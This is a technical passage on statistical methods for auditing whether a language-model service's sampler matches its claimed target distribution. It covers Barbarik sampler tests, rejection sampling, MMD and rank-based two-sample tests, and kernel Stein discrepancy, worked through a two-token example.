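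All of these samples would have to be responses to the same prompt. The formula also assumes that the auditor knows the target probability of every response, which requires knowing Z. Pote and Meel (2022) note in *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* that if the target is available only through samples, the test needs at least on the order of k^(2/3) samples. With two plausible tokens per position, that is about 11 billion, even if the decoder's distribution is far from the target.

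Measuring the distance, so that the test can tolerate small errors, takes even more samples. Price and colleagues cite a lower bound on the order of k/(ε² · log k), which here is tens of trillions of samples before dividing by ε².

Without a length limit, the number of possible responses is infinite. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) truncates the set of texts to a finite one and applies a standard test to it. The method requires a target that a weighted automaton (a kind of finite-state machine) can describe, and a weighted automaton generally can't describe a language model reweighted by a neural reward model.

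A target with a small beta or a large alpha may need far fewer samples than the worst case, because it can put nearly all its probability on a few responses. An auditor can also check a single test quantity, such as the proportion of texts ending in b, instead of trying to catch every error. This takes on the order of 1/ε² samples for any k, but misses errors that leave that quantity unchanged.

### Testing a sampler on two outcomes at a time

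An auditor can avoid the barrier if they can restrict the sampler to two outcomes, y and y′, and make it choose between them repeatedly. The target's odds of y against y′ are w(y)/w(y′), so the auditor doesn't need Z. The number of choices needed to estimate the sampler's odds doesn't depend on how many other outcomes there are.

*On Testing of Uniform Samplers* (Chakraborty and Meel, 2019) presents a practical test called Barbarik, based on this idea. Barbarik tests whether a program that returns random solutions to a Boolean formula returns all of them with equal probability. A solution is an assignment of true or false to n variables that satisfies a set of constraints. The number of samples Barbarik needs depends on the tolerances but not on the number of solutions. Barbarik certified one of three samplers as uniform and showed that the other two were not.

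Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, extended the approach to unequal weights. Their test, Barbarik2, repeats these steps:

1. Draw one solution, y, from the sampler under test and another, y′, from a trusted but slow sampler of the target. If they are the same, start a new round.
2. Calculate the target's odds, w(y)/w(y′).
3. Write a new formula that only y and y′ satisfy, padded with extra variables so that it resembles the original.
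4. Run the sampler under test on the new formula many times and count how often it returns y.
5. Reject if y appears clearly more often than the target's odds imply. Otherwise start a new round, and accept after a fixed number of rounds.

A sampler far from the target returns some solutions too often, and the trusted sampler is likely to supply ones that the tested sampler returns too rarely, so some round will probably pair one of each. In the two-token example, the decoder that swaps ab and bb always passed the test that counts final b's. Barbarik2 would pair ab from this decoder with bb from the target in 44% of rounds. When limited to these two texts, the target picks ab 17% of the time and the decoder picks it 83% of the time, so twenty draws would usually expose the decoder.

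Barbarik2 accepts with probability at least 1 − δ if the sampler gives every solution a probability within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct one. It rejects with probability at least 1 − δ if the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the correct one is at least η/2. The guarantee requires η to be more than 6ε. The sample bound grows with the square of the tilt, the largest ratio between the weights of two solutions.

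Rejection also depends on an assumption that Meel and colleagues call subquery consistency, which requires the sampler to choose y and y′ in the same proportion on the two-solution formula as on the original. No one knows how to test this assumption. If it fails, a bad sampler might behave well on the two-solution formula and pass, though a sampler within the acceptance threshold still passes with the stated probability. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) warns that Barbarik's results are also unreliable if its trusted sampler is not uniform.

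Meel and colleagues used the Barbarik2 test on three samplers and 72 problems, with at most 14 rounds per test. Only one sampler had a proof of accuracy, and Barbarik2 accepted it on all 35 problems that the sampler could handle. It rejected the other two on 68 and 62 of the 72 problems. In the results they list, accepting a sampler usually took around 100,000 samples, compared with theoretical maximums of 30 million or more, and some rejections took fewer than 5,000.

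Pote and Meel's Barbarik3 removes the dependence on tilt. It groups solutions into buckets whose target probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. It first checks that the sampler lands in each bucket about as often as it should, and then compares pairs from within the same bucket. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Barbarik3 finished on all 87 real-life benchmark problems, while Barbarik2 finished on 16 within the limits of 16 hours and 100 million samples. On a problem with 55 variables, Barbarik3 used 125,000 samples. Barbarik2 can use fewer samples because it stops at the first suspicious pair. On one problem it rejected after 2,817 samples, while Barbarik3 used 58,000.

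These counts are for very coarse tests. Meel and colleagues set η = 1.6, which is a total variation distance of 0.8, and Pote and Meel used a distance of 0.9. Both allowed a 20% chance of error. Every wrong decoder considered so far in the two-token example is within 0.529 of its target, so neither test is guaranteed to reject any of them. With ε = 0, lowering Barbarik3's threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 multiplies one term of its query bound by about 6,600 and the other by 81.

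Barbarik3 is also harder to apply to text, because it requires the exact target probability of each sampled solution, including Z. Barbarik2 needs only weight ratios and one exact target sample per round, which may be practical even when each such sample takes a lot of computation. The tilt makes Barbarik2 difficult to use on text, because two long responses can have such different weights that the less likely one would almost never appear in a feasible number of draws.

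### How much can a prefix query do?

An auditor can also restrict a language model's output by fixing the first few tokens and asking for a continuation. Because the base model generates text from left to right, its continuation is an exact sample from its own distribution, conditioned on that opening. This prefix query leaves many possible responses, compared with two for a pair query.

Prefix queries can still be used to estimate the odds between two responses, y and y′. For each response, the auditor samples repeatedly after every prefix to estimate the probability of the next token, then multiplies these estimates. The ratio of the two products estimates q(y)/q(y′), which the auditor compares with w(y)/w(y′). *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2025) proves that estimating the probability of one string of n binary choices to relative accuracy ε takes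 on the order of n²/ε² prefix samples. For 50 choices and 10% accuracy, this is 250,000 samples, up to a constant factor.

*Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to measure a sampler's distance from a known distribution. Its method, CubeProbeEst, draws outputs from the sampler, estimates the probability of each by fixing one choice at a time, and compares the estimate with the known probability. With a permitted error of 0.3 in the distance, it took about 3.4 million samples for 11 binary choices and 48 million for 41. Testing takes more samples when both distributions are unknown. For that case, *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) reduced the bound for n binary choices from order n⁵ to order n³.

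Reading the next-token probabilities is much cheaper than estimating them from samples. Price and colleagues use the fact that the distance between q and π is the average, over responses from q, of

max(0, 1 − π(y)/q(y))

In the two-token example, for the decoder that guides only the last token, aa and ab each contribute 0.118 to this average and the other texts contribute nothing. The total is 0.235, the correct distance. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so 185 responses are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, regardless of their length.

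On a synthetic problem, Price and colleagues needed about 600 times as many queries to estimate the probabilities from samples as to read them directly. On real model outputs, a simple sampling-based estimator gave a distance of 0.16 instead of 0.586, even after 250,000 draws per response. Most responses contained at least one token with a probability below about one in a thousand, which takes thousands of draws to estimate.

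The auditor can calculate both q(y) and π(y) token by token when comparing two language models or two token-by-token decoders. Comparing either kind with a reward-tilted target requires an estimate of the normalizing constant Z.

### Decoders that score only complete responses

A prefix query is informative about a decoder only if the decoder continues from the prefix as it would in a normal run. Token-by-token guidance meets this condition when each choice depends only on the text so far. Best-of-N does not, because it chooses among responses only after completing them.

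In the two-token example, 45% of best-of-4's normal outputs that start with a end in b. If the auditor instead fixes a as the first token and runs best-of-4 from there, all four candidates start with a, and the result ends in b with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. When the first token is b, the corresponding figures are 88% and 94%. An auditor who combined the correct first-token proportions with the continuation probabilities from the fixed-token runs would calculate a distance of 0.064 from the target, almost twice the true 0.034.

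The mismatch can be evidence against the provider's claim if the provider says that the decoder follows the target from any prefix as well as from the original prompt. An exact sampler would give the same proportions in normal and restarted runs. After a, the target ends in b half the time, so 34% in the restarted runs contradicts that claim. But if the provider's claim covers only normal runs, the restarted runs are not evidence against it.

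The auditor could get the correct conditional samples by running the whole decoder normally and keeping only the responses that start with the chosen prefix. This works for short prefixes, but a prefix of 20 tokens, each with probability one half, takes about a million runs per usable response.

Pair queries have a similar problem. A provider could use a grammar mask to restrict the output to ab and bb, imitating the two-solution formula in Barbarik2. The masked base model would return each text half the time, even though it normally returns bb five times as often as ab, so this query violates subquery consistency. Alternatively, the provider could give the selection step of soft best-of-N these two texts as its only candidates. It would again choose each half the time, because their rewards are equal. This would confirm that the selection rule works as described, but the target's odds also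 depend on how often the base model proposes each text, which this query doesn't test.

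## Can samples be compared with exact target samples?

An auditor who has exact samples from the target can test a decoder from its text alone, by checking whether the two sets of responses could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) notes that there is no direct way to sample exactly from a reward-tilted distribution, except one token at a time. However, an auditor with the base model and the reward model can get exact samples by rejection sampling, which draws responses from the base model and discards some of them.

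### Rejection sampling

This method, called rejection sampling, uses r_max, the highest reward that any response to the prompt can earn:

1. Draw a response y from the base model.
2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Keep y if u is below exp((r(y) − r_max)/beta). Otherwise discard it and start again.

Each attempt produces and keeps y with probability p(y) · exp((r(y) − r_max)/beta), which is the target weight w(y) divided by exp(r_max/beta). This divisor is the same for every response, so the kept responses follow the target, and the auditor does not need Z.

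In the two-token example, the auditor keeps every text ending in b and one in nine of those ending in a. An attempt ends with aa being kept with probability 0.05, ab with 0.05, ba with 0.028 and bb with 0.25. The sum is the acceptance rate, 3.40/9 = 0.378, and dividing each probability by it gives the target probabilities.

Sampling this way can take far fewer draws than estimating Z. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) reports that when the ratio of target to base probability has a fixed upper limit, the number of draws needed for a sample whose distribution is within distance ε of the target grows with log(1/ε), while estimating Z to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² draws. In the two-token example, ten draws yield at least one accepted text with probability 99%, while estimating Z with a standard error of 1% takes about 11,600 draws.

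Many papers use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-N, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, so an auditor should check which method a provider means. Soft best-of-N is closer to actual rejection sampling. *Q-Probe* (2024) describes it as an approximation to rejection sampling that fixes the number of draws in advance.

### How quickly does the acceptance rate fall?

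*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows that the acceptance rate is the average of exp((r − r_max)/beta) over responses sampled from the base model. This rate approaches 1 as beta grows, and it approaches the base model's probability of producing a highest-reward response as beta falls towards zero.

In the two-token example, the acceptance rate can't fall below 30%, because that share of base-model texts earns the maximum reward. In real text, the best response may be extremely rare. Suppose one response in a million earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The auditor then accepts 37% of draws at beta = 1, about one in 22,000 at beta = 0.1, and one in a million at beta = 0.05.

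Longer responses can have the same effect at a fixed beta. If a 50-token text consists of 25 independent copies of the two-token example and its reward is the sum of their rewards, the acceptance rate is 0.378^25, or about one in 37 billion.

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, used as their target GPT-2 small, an early language model, conditioned on the text containing the word "Wikileaks". Rejection sampling gives exact samples from this target by discarding texts without the word, but it keeps only about one draw in 10,000.

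For a power distribution, the auditor can accept y with probability p(y)^(alpha − 1), which is always a valid probability because p(y) is at most 1. But with alpha = 4, a 50-token response whose tokens each have probability one half would be accepted with probability 2^(−150).

### What if the maximum reward is unknown?

Any value at or above the true maximum keeps the samples exact, but larger values lower the acceptance rate. If the reward model's scores always lie between 0 and 1, the auditor can use 1. Without such a limit, the auditor has to guess the maximum, because there are too many possible responses to search.

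Liu and colleagues estimate acceptance probabilities from 64 candidates per prompt, so their guarantee holds only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. Their algorithm also returns distinct responses, which suits collecting training data but not an audit. In the two-token example, bb should make up about two thirds of the reference sample, but an algorithm that never repeats a response would return it only once.

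If the guess is too low, the highest-reward responses get too little probability. Eikema and colleagues show that the sampler then follows the target weights, but with each weight's ratio to the base probability capped. Suppose an auditor of the two-token example assumes that the largest multiplier is 5 instead of 9. The acceptance rate rises to 0.44, but only 68.2% of the accepted texts end in b, instead of 79.4%. The total variation distance between the reference and the target is now 0.112, so with enough samples the test will reject a perfect decoder.

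Eikema and colleagues prove that this distance is at most the target probability of the responses above the cap. Huang and colleagues measure the target probability that the cap removes. An auditor can estimate either quantity from base-model draws, but the estimate will miss any high-reward responses the draws don't include.

Sometimes the ratio of target probability to proposal probability has no finite maximum, which makes exact rejection sampling impossible. Eikema and colleagues give the example of sampling from a Poisson distribution with mean 11 using draws from one with mean 10. A version that caps the ratio accepts a quarter of its draws and gets within 0.0001 of the target, because the target rarely produces values whose ratio exceeds the cap.

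A small error like this may be tolerable. If the reference sampler is within distance ε of the target, using n reference samples raises the test's false-positive rate by at most n · ε. For 250 samples and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 2.5 percentage points.

The auditor can also replace the base model with a proposal model closer to the target, but its largest probability ratio is usually unknown. Eikema and colleagues used a model fine-tuned to approximate a target distribution of scientists' biographies, half of them about women. When their sampler accepted one draw in ten, its distance from the target was 0.27, which is far too large for a reference sample. It nearly matched the target when it accepted one draw in a thousand.

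### Comparing two samples

Once the auditor has exact target samples, a common way to compare them with the decoder's output is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a general test. The auditor chooses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two texts are. If y and y′ are independent draws from the target, and z and z′ are independent draws from the decoder, then

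MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

If the distributions are equal, texts are as similar across the two samples as within them, and the result is zero. With n responses in each sample, an unbiased estimate is

1/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{i≠j} [k(y_i, y_j) + k(z_i, z_j)] − (2/n²) · Σ_{i,j} k(y_i, z_j)

The first sum leaves out each text's comparison with itself, which would inflate the similarity within samples. The estimate can be negative by chance.

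For example, suppose the exact target samples are bb, bb, bb and ab, and the decoder returns aa, aa, ab and ba. The kernel counts the positions where two texts have the same token. The average similarity is 1.5 within the target sample, 1.0 within the decoder's sample and 0.625 between them, so the estimate is 1.5 + 1.0 − 2 · 0.625 = 1.25.

A permutation test shows whether 1.25 is surprisingly large. If the decoder is correct, all eight texts come from the same distribution, and their labels are arbitrary. The auditor therefore divides the texts into two groups of four in every possible way and recalculates the estimate each time. Of the 70 divisions, 6 give 1.25 or more, so the p-value is 6/70 = 0.086. At a 5% false-positive rate, the auditor does not reject the hypothesis that the decoder is correct. With larger samples there are too many divisions to list, so the auditor instead shuffles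 the labels at random several hundred times.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues used MMD to test whether commercial services delivered the Llama models they advertised. They first measured the test's power on five open models, using altered versions with lower numerical precision or a statistical watermark. Each test used 25 prompts asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with up to 50 tokens per response.

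They compared three kernels. The Hamming kernel counts the positions where two texts match, the all-substrings kernel compares how often every possible substring appears in each text, and the one-hot kernel checks only whether the texts are identical. They also tried two standard tests based on counts of each distinct response.

The Hamming kernel usually needed the fewest samples. With an average of 10 responses per prompt from each side, its median power across the alterations was 77.4% at a 5% false-positive rate. On Llama-3 8B, its power was 100% for watermarking, 93% for 4-bit precision and 79% for 8-bit precision. The one-hot kernel had only 4% to 5% power, because two responses were almost never identical. But the Hamming test detected 8-bit precision in Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, and it had little power against 16-bit precision.

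Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each is one model served by one company) from nine providers in summer 2024. Since a provider might reasonably use either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, they rejected an endpoint only if it differed from both at the 1% level. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged endpoints that failed at least half the time.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's released weights: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

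A pass was weaker evidence than a failure, because the same procedure flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B in none of the trials and an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B in only 12%. A failure does not identify the cause. It also does not show that the answers are worse, since differences in MMD were only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on programming problems.

### A rank-based uniformity test

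Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one response per prompt from the service, which also makes the audit harder for a provider to recognise. It works as follows:

1. For each of 100 prompts, collect one response from the service and 100 from the reference model.
2. Score every response by its average log-rank. A token has rank 1 if the reference model considers it the most likely next token, rank 2 if it is second, and so on.
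3. Find the proportion of reference responses that score below the service's response, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether the 100 proportions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far they are from a uniform distribution.

If the two models are the same, the service's response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Zhu and colleagues chose log-rank from five candidate scores because it separated models best.

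They compared this test with MMD, which used 10 prompts and 10 responses per prompt from each side. A third test pooled the log-rank scores from all prompts and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two sides' cumulative distributions. The table gives average power as the proportion of responses from a lower-precision substitute rises from 0 to 100%.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD | Pooled scores |
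|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |

The rank test did best on all three 4-bit models, but no test reliably detected the 8-bit versions. The pooled test used the same scores as the rank test but did much worse, probably because differences between prompts hid the smaller differences between models.

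The tests used equal numbers of responses from the service, but the rank test used 10,000 responses from the reference model and MMD used 100. This difference matters little when the reference is an open model running on the auditor's own computer.

On live services, the two tests mostly agreed. The exception was a Mistral endpoint that MMD rejected every time and the rank test rejected 19% of the time. The service omitted the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%.

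Both tests lose power when the auditor doesn't know how an honest provider would configure the model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) adapted them to tolerate 16 to 18 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, truncation rules, repetition penalties and system prompts. In experiments on two models with 200 requests, neither test ever detected a provider that substituted a cheaper model for 10% of responses. The paper's own test, which counts responses that remain improbable under the claimed model after adjusting for temperature, detected the main substitutes 33% of the time on one model and 89% on the other. A vague claim about the decoder would cause the same problem, because the auditor would have to tolerate every policy that fits the claim.

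### What should the test compare?

The kernel determines which errors MMD can find. With the one-hot kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal, but the test depends on repeated responses and is therefore limited by the sample-size barrier. The Hamming kernel also uses partial matches between texts, but Gao and colleagues show that it compares only how often each token appears at each position.

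In the two-token example, suppose a decoder chooses the two tokens independently, starting with `a` 26.5% of the time and ending with `b` 79.4% of the time. Both proportions match the target, so the Hamming MMD is exactly zero, and a test based on it can't detect the mismatch however many samples it uses. But the decoder returns `ab` 21.0% of the time instead of 13.2%, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.156.

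The rank test has a similar limitation, because it can detect only errors that change the distribution of its score. If the score were the reward, the test could not detect the error in the decoder that swaps ab and bb.

An auditor could instead compare semantic embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. This would reduce sensitivity to formatting, such as a missing space, and might reveal a shift in topic or tone. But two solutions to a math problem might have nearly identical embeddings even if only one has the right answer, and the reward may depend on that difference. If the kernel is the inner product of two embeddings, MMD compares only the average embedding of each set of samples. Other kernels can compare the whole distribution of embeddings, but none can distinguish texts whose embeddings are the same.

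An auditor can train a classifier on some of the responses to find differences between target samples and decoder outputs, then measure its accuracy on the rest. With 1,000 held-out responses, half from each source, accuracy above about 52.6% would justify rejecting, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that both sources have the same distribution. A poor classifier reduces the test's power but does not raise its false-alarm rate. The drawback is that the classifier needs a lot of training data. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 outputs per model version, and these still could not detect lower numerical precision.

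### The cost of sampling a tilted target

Model Equality Testing and the rank test both test which model a service runs. For an open model, every run of the reference gives an exact sample. For a reward-tilted target, the auditor needs 1/(acceptance rate) base-model responses on average to get each exact sample, and has to score all of them with the reward model.

| Acceptance rate | Base responses for 250 exact samples (Gao and colleagues' test) | Base responses for 10,000 (rank test) |
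|---|---|---|
| 0.378 (two-token example) | about 660 | about 26,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 37 billion (50-token example) | 9.3 trillion | 370 trillion |

Permutation tests reuse the samples already drawn instead of requiring new ones. In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues estimated p-values by repeatedly drawing both samples from the reference. That would take far too much computation here, but permutation gave similar power. Collecting more decoder outputs would probably help only a little. When they kept one sample at 250 and increased the other to as many as 10,000, MMD's power rose only slightly.

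The auditor could also reverse the rank test by ranking one exact sample among 100 decoder outputs for each prompt. The ranks are still uniform if the decoder is correct, and the test needs only 100 exact samples instead of 10,000.

Longer responses are harder to compare as well as to sample. Gao and colleagues kept the sample size at 250 and increased the response length from 1 to 50 tokens. Tests using the Hamming and all-substrings kernels kept more of their power than the other tests, which lost it rapidly. But when they compared Llama-3 8B responses as strings of up to 1,000 characters instead of 50 tokens, the Hamming test's power to detect 4-bit precision fell from 93% to 38%. Using 50 responses per prompt instead of 10 raised it to about 100%.

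An auditor can regain some statistical power by comparing only the first few tokens of each response, but will miss later errors. Exact samples still take just as much computation, because the auditor has to complete each response before the reward model can score it.

Exact samples are also easiest to get where a decoder is least likely to need testing. When the acceptance rate is 0.378, as in the two-token example, soft best-of-16 is already within 0.029 of the target, and the provider could use rejection sampling instead. When the acceptance rate is one in 10,000, 16 candidates will rarely include a response that rejection sampling would accept, so the decoder may be far from its target, but an auditor needs millions of base-model responses to check. If the provider lets the auditor raise beta, the auditor can test the same code on a weaker tilt, but a decoder that passes that test may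 still fail at the advertised setting.

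## How does a Stein test avoid the normalising constant?

A Stein test uses only the decoder's responses and the ratios between target weights, which an auditor can compute from base-model probabilities and reward scores. It doesn't need exact samples from the target.

A Stein test uses functions whose average under the target is zero, and checks whether their average over the decoder's responses is close to zero. For example, if x follows the standard normal distribution, 1 − x² averages to zero. If 1 − x² averages 0.5 over a large sample, the sample almost certainly came from some other distribution. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, 2026) traces this idea to the statistician Charles Stein, who used it to measure errors in the central limit theorem.

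*A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests* (Liu, Lee and Jordan, 2016) builds a test for continuous data from the gradient of the target's log density. If the density is w(x)/Z, its logarithm is log w(x) − log Z, and the normalising constant Z drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on x. Text has no such gradient, since a token cannot change by a tiny amount. Stein tests for text instead compare each response with its neighbourhood, a set of edited versions of that response.

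### Balanced flows between neighbouring texts

Suppose that x and y are two texts that differ by one edit. Imagine a process that starts from the decoder's responses and jumps at random between neighbouring texts, moving from x to y at the rate g(π(y)/π(x)), where

g(t) = t/(1 + t)

If y has nine times the target probability of x, the process moves from x to y at rate 0.9 and from y to x at rate 0.1. The flow from x to y is the decoder's probability of returning x, multiplied by the rate of moving from x to y. When the decoder follows the target, this flow is

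π(x) · g(π(y)/π(x)) = π(x) · π(y)/(π(x) + π(y))

Exchanging x and y leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the flow from y to x equals the flow from x to y, and the two cancel. Statisticians call this property detailed balance. If the decoder returns x and y in the wrong proportion, one flow is larger than the other.

The auditor only calculates the rates of this process and never runs it. The rates depend on the target only through the ratio π(y)/π(x), in which Z cancels. This ratio is p(y)/p(x) · exp((r(y) − r(x))/beta) for a reward-tilted target and (p(y)/p(x))^alpha for a power distribution. The auditor doesn't need the decoder's probabilities either, because averaging over the decoder's responses weights each text by how often the decoder produces it.

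To combine the flows, the auditor chooses a test function f, which assigns a number to every text, and computes

(A f)(x) = Σ_{y in N(x)} g(π(y)/π(x)) · (f(y) − f(x))

Here N(x) is the neighbourhood of x. The formula gives the rate at which the process would change f, starting from x. Its average under the target is zero because the flows between each pair of neighbours cancel. Hodgkinson, Salomone and Roosta (2020) proposed this formula, the Zanella-Stein operator, in *The reproducing Stein kernel approach for post-hoc corrected sampling*, as part of a general method for turning random processes into Stein tests. The operator is named after the underlying jump process, which *Accelerated Sampling on Discrete Spaces with Non-Reversible Markov Processes* (2019) calls the Zanella process.

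Other choices of g also work, provided that g(t) = t · g(1/t) for every positive t, which makes the two flows equal. A function that satisfies this condition is called a balancing function. Examples are the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule min{1, t} and √t, which *Gradient Estimation with Discrete Stein Operators* (2022) lists alongside t/(1 + t) and several other kinds of operator. For text, t/(1 + t) has the advantage that it never exceeds 1. If correcting a typing error makes a response a million times more likely, √t gives that edit a rate of 1,000, which could outweigh all the other edits in the sample.

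### The calculation in the two-token example

The decoder that applies guidance only at the last token returns aa with probability 0.25, ab with 0.25, ba with 0.05 and bb with 0.45. Its total variation distance from the target is 0.235.

Suppose the auditor edits only the last token. The texts aa and ab have equal target weights, so the process moves between them at rate 0.5 in each direction, and the flow each way is 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.125. The text bb has nine times the weight of ba, so the flow from ba to bb is 0.05 · 0.9 = 0.045, and the flow back is 0.45 · 0.1 = 0.045. The flows in each pair cancel, so the discrepancy is zero for every test function, and collecting more responses would not help.

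Edits to the first token give a different result:

| Text | Edited text | Target ratio | Rate | Decoder's probability | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | ba | 0.556 | 0.357 | 0.25 | 0.089 |
| ba | aa | 1.8 | 0.643 | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| ab | bb | 5 | 0.833 | 0.25 | 0.208 |
| bb | ab | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.45 | 0.075 |

Let f be 1 for texts that start with b and 0 for all others. The average of (A f)(x) is the net flow from texts starting with a to texts starting with b. The pair ab and bb contributes 0.208 − 0.075 = 0.133, and the pair aa and ba contributes 0.089 − 0.032 = 0.057, for a total of 0.190. The total is positive because the decoder starts with a too often.

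With 50 responses from a correct decoder, the average of (A f)(x) would have a standard error of about 0.056. The guided decoder's discrepancy of 0.190 is more than three standard errors above zero, so a two-sided test at the 5% level would reject that decoder about 90% of the time. The decoder that exchanges ab and bb has exactly the right average reward, but its discrepancy is larger, at 0.529 with the same edits and test function.

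The neighbourhood must therefore meet two conditions, which Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton (2023) set out in *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models*. It must be symmetric, meaning that if y is a neighbour of x, then x is a neighbour of y. Symmetry is enough to make the discrepancy zero for a correct decoder. There must also be a chain of edits from any text to any other. Last-token edits never turn a text starting with "a" into one starting with "b", so a test that uses only those edits can't detect whether the decoder produces the two groups in the right proportions.

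### From one test function to a kernel Stein discrepancy

A single test function can still miss an error even when the neighbourhood is suitable. For example, the decoder that chooses its two tokens independently, each with the right overall frequency, has a net flow of 0.078 from ab to bb under first-token edits, and an equal flow from ba to aa. The two flows cancel in the average for "starts with b", which is exactly zero. A test function that equals 1 only for bb would give 0.078 and reveal the error.

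The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) therefore takes the largest average over a whole family of test functions:

KSD = max over f of |E_q[(A f)(x)]|

The kernel k defines the family, which contains weighted combinations of functions such as "similarity to bb". Each combination is scaled so that its size, or norm, is at most 1. Without this limit, multiplying f by ten would multiply the discrepancy by ten.

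The auditor does not have to search for the best f, because the maximum has an exact formula. If x and x′ are two independent responses from the decoder, then KSD² is the average of

h(x, x′) = Σ_{y in N(x)} Σ_{y′ in N(x′)} g(π(y)/π(x)) · g(π(y′)/π(x′)) · [k(y, y′) + k(x, x′) − k(x, y′) − k(y, x′)]

The bracket is positive when the two edits change their texts in similar ways and negative when the changes are opposite. A large positive average means the target favours the same kind of change to many of the decoder's responses.

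For example, let the kernel count the positions where two texts have the same token, and allow only first-token edits. The bracket is then 2 if x and x′ start with the same token and −2 if they don't. The texts aa and ab give 2 · 0.357 · 0.833 = 0.595, while ab and bb give −2 · 0.833 · 0.167 = −0.278. For the guided decoder, KSD² is 2 · 0.190² = 0.073.

With this kernel, KSD is zero for the decoder that chooses its tokens independently, even if the auditor edits both positions. MMD with this kernel also fails to detect that decoder. If the number of possible texts is finite, as it is under a length limit, a connected neighbourhood and a kernel that can distinguish any two distributions ensure that KSD is zero only for a correct decoder. The one-hot kernel can distinguish any two distributions, but as Baum and colleagues point out, it treats all distinct texts as equally unrelated, so it may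 work poorly in practice.

### When is the discrepancy too large?

With n responses, the auditor estimates KSD² by averaging h over all pairs of different responses:

U = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} h(x_i, x_j)

This is a U-statistic, an unbiased average over pairs, and like the MMD estimate it can be negative by chance. The wild bootstrap estimates how large U would be if the decoder were correct:

1. Draw a random weight W_i for each response, such as +1 or −1 with equal probability.
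2. Multiply each h(x_i, x_j) by W_i · W_j and recalculate the average.
3. Repeat many times, and reject if U exceeds 95% of the results.

Suppose the decoder returns aa, ab, ab and bb. With the position-matching kernel and first-token edits, U = 0.317. Of the 16 possible combinations of signs, 4 give a U at least this large, so the p-value is 0.25. Four responses are not enough to reject the decoder, although U is well above its long-run average of 0.073.

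Liu, Lee and Jordan use random counts instead of signs, and so do Baum and colleagues. They draw n times from the responses with replacement, count how often each one comes up and subtract its expected share. With either kind of weight, the auditor reuses the values of h already calculated and needs no samples from the target. But this bootstrap gives the correct false-positive rate only as the sample grows, and Baum and colleagues warn that it may not suit small samples.

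The alternative is a parametric bootstrap, which draws new sets of responses from the target and calculates U for each set. This avoids the large-sample approximation but brings back the problem of getting exact samples. For 500 sets of 30 responses, the auditor would need 15,000 exact samples.

### Texts of different lengths

Earlier Stein tests for discrete data required every item to have the same length. Baum and colleagues introduced an operator for sequences of varying length, to their knowledge the first. In their simplest neighbourhood, a text's neighbours are the texts made by adding a token at the end, or by deleting or replacing the last token. Any text can be reached from any other by deleting tokens one at a time and then adding new ones. This neighbourhood gave a relatively weak test, however, because no step changes the middle of a text directly. Their main version allows insertions,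 deletions and replacements at each of the last J positions, or anywhere in the text if J is unlimited.

In a comparison of neighbourhoods on 12 synthetic problems, editing more positions increased detection power, with diminishing returns. Trying fewer replacement tokens at each position had no notable effect, which is encouraging for language models because their vocabularies are far too large to try in full. A kernel that counts shared runs of consecutive tokens always did better than one that compares texts position by position. With the shared-runs kernel, using only replacements did slightly better than using all three kinds of edit.

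In another experiment, the target was a random walk around a circle of eight symbols. At each step the walk moves one place left or right with equal probability, and after each step it ends with probability 1/20. The faulty version sometimes stays in place at one particular symbol. Even at the largest error tested, this affects only about one step in 32.

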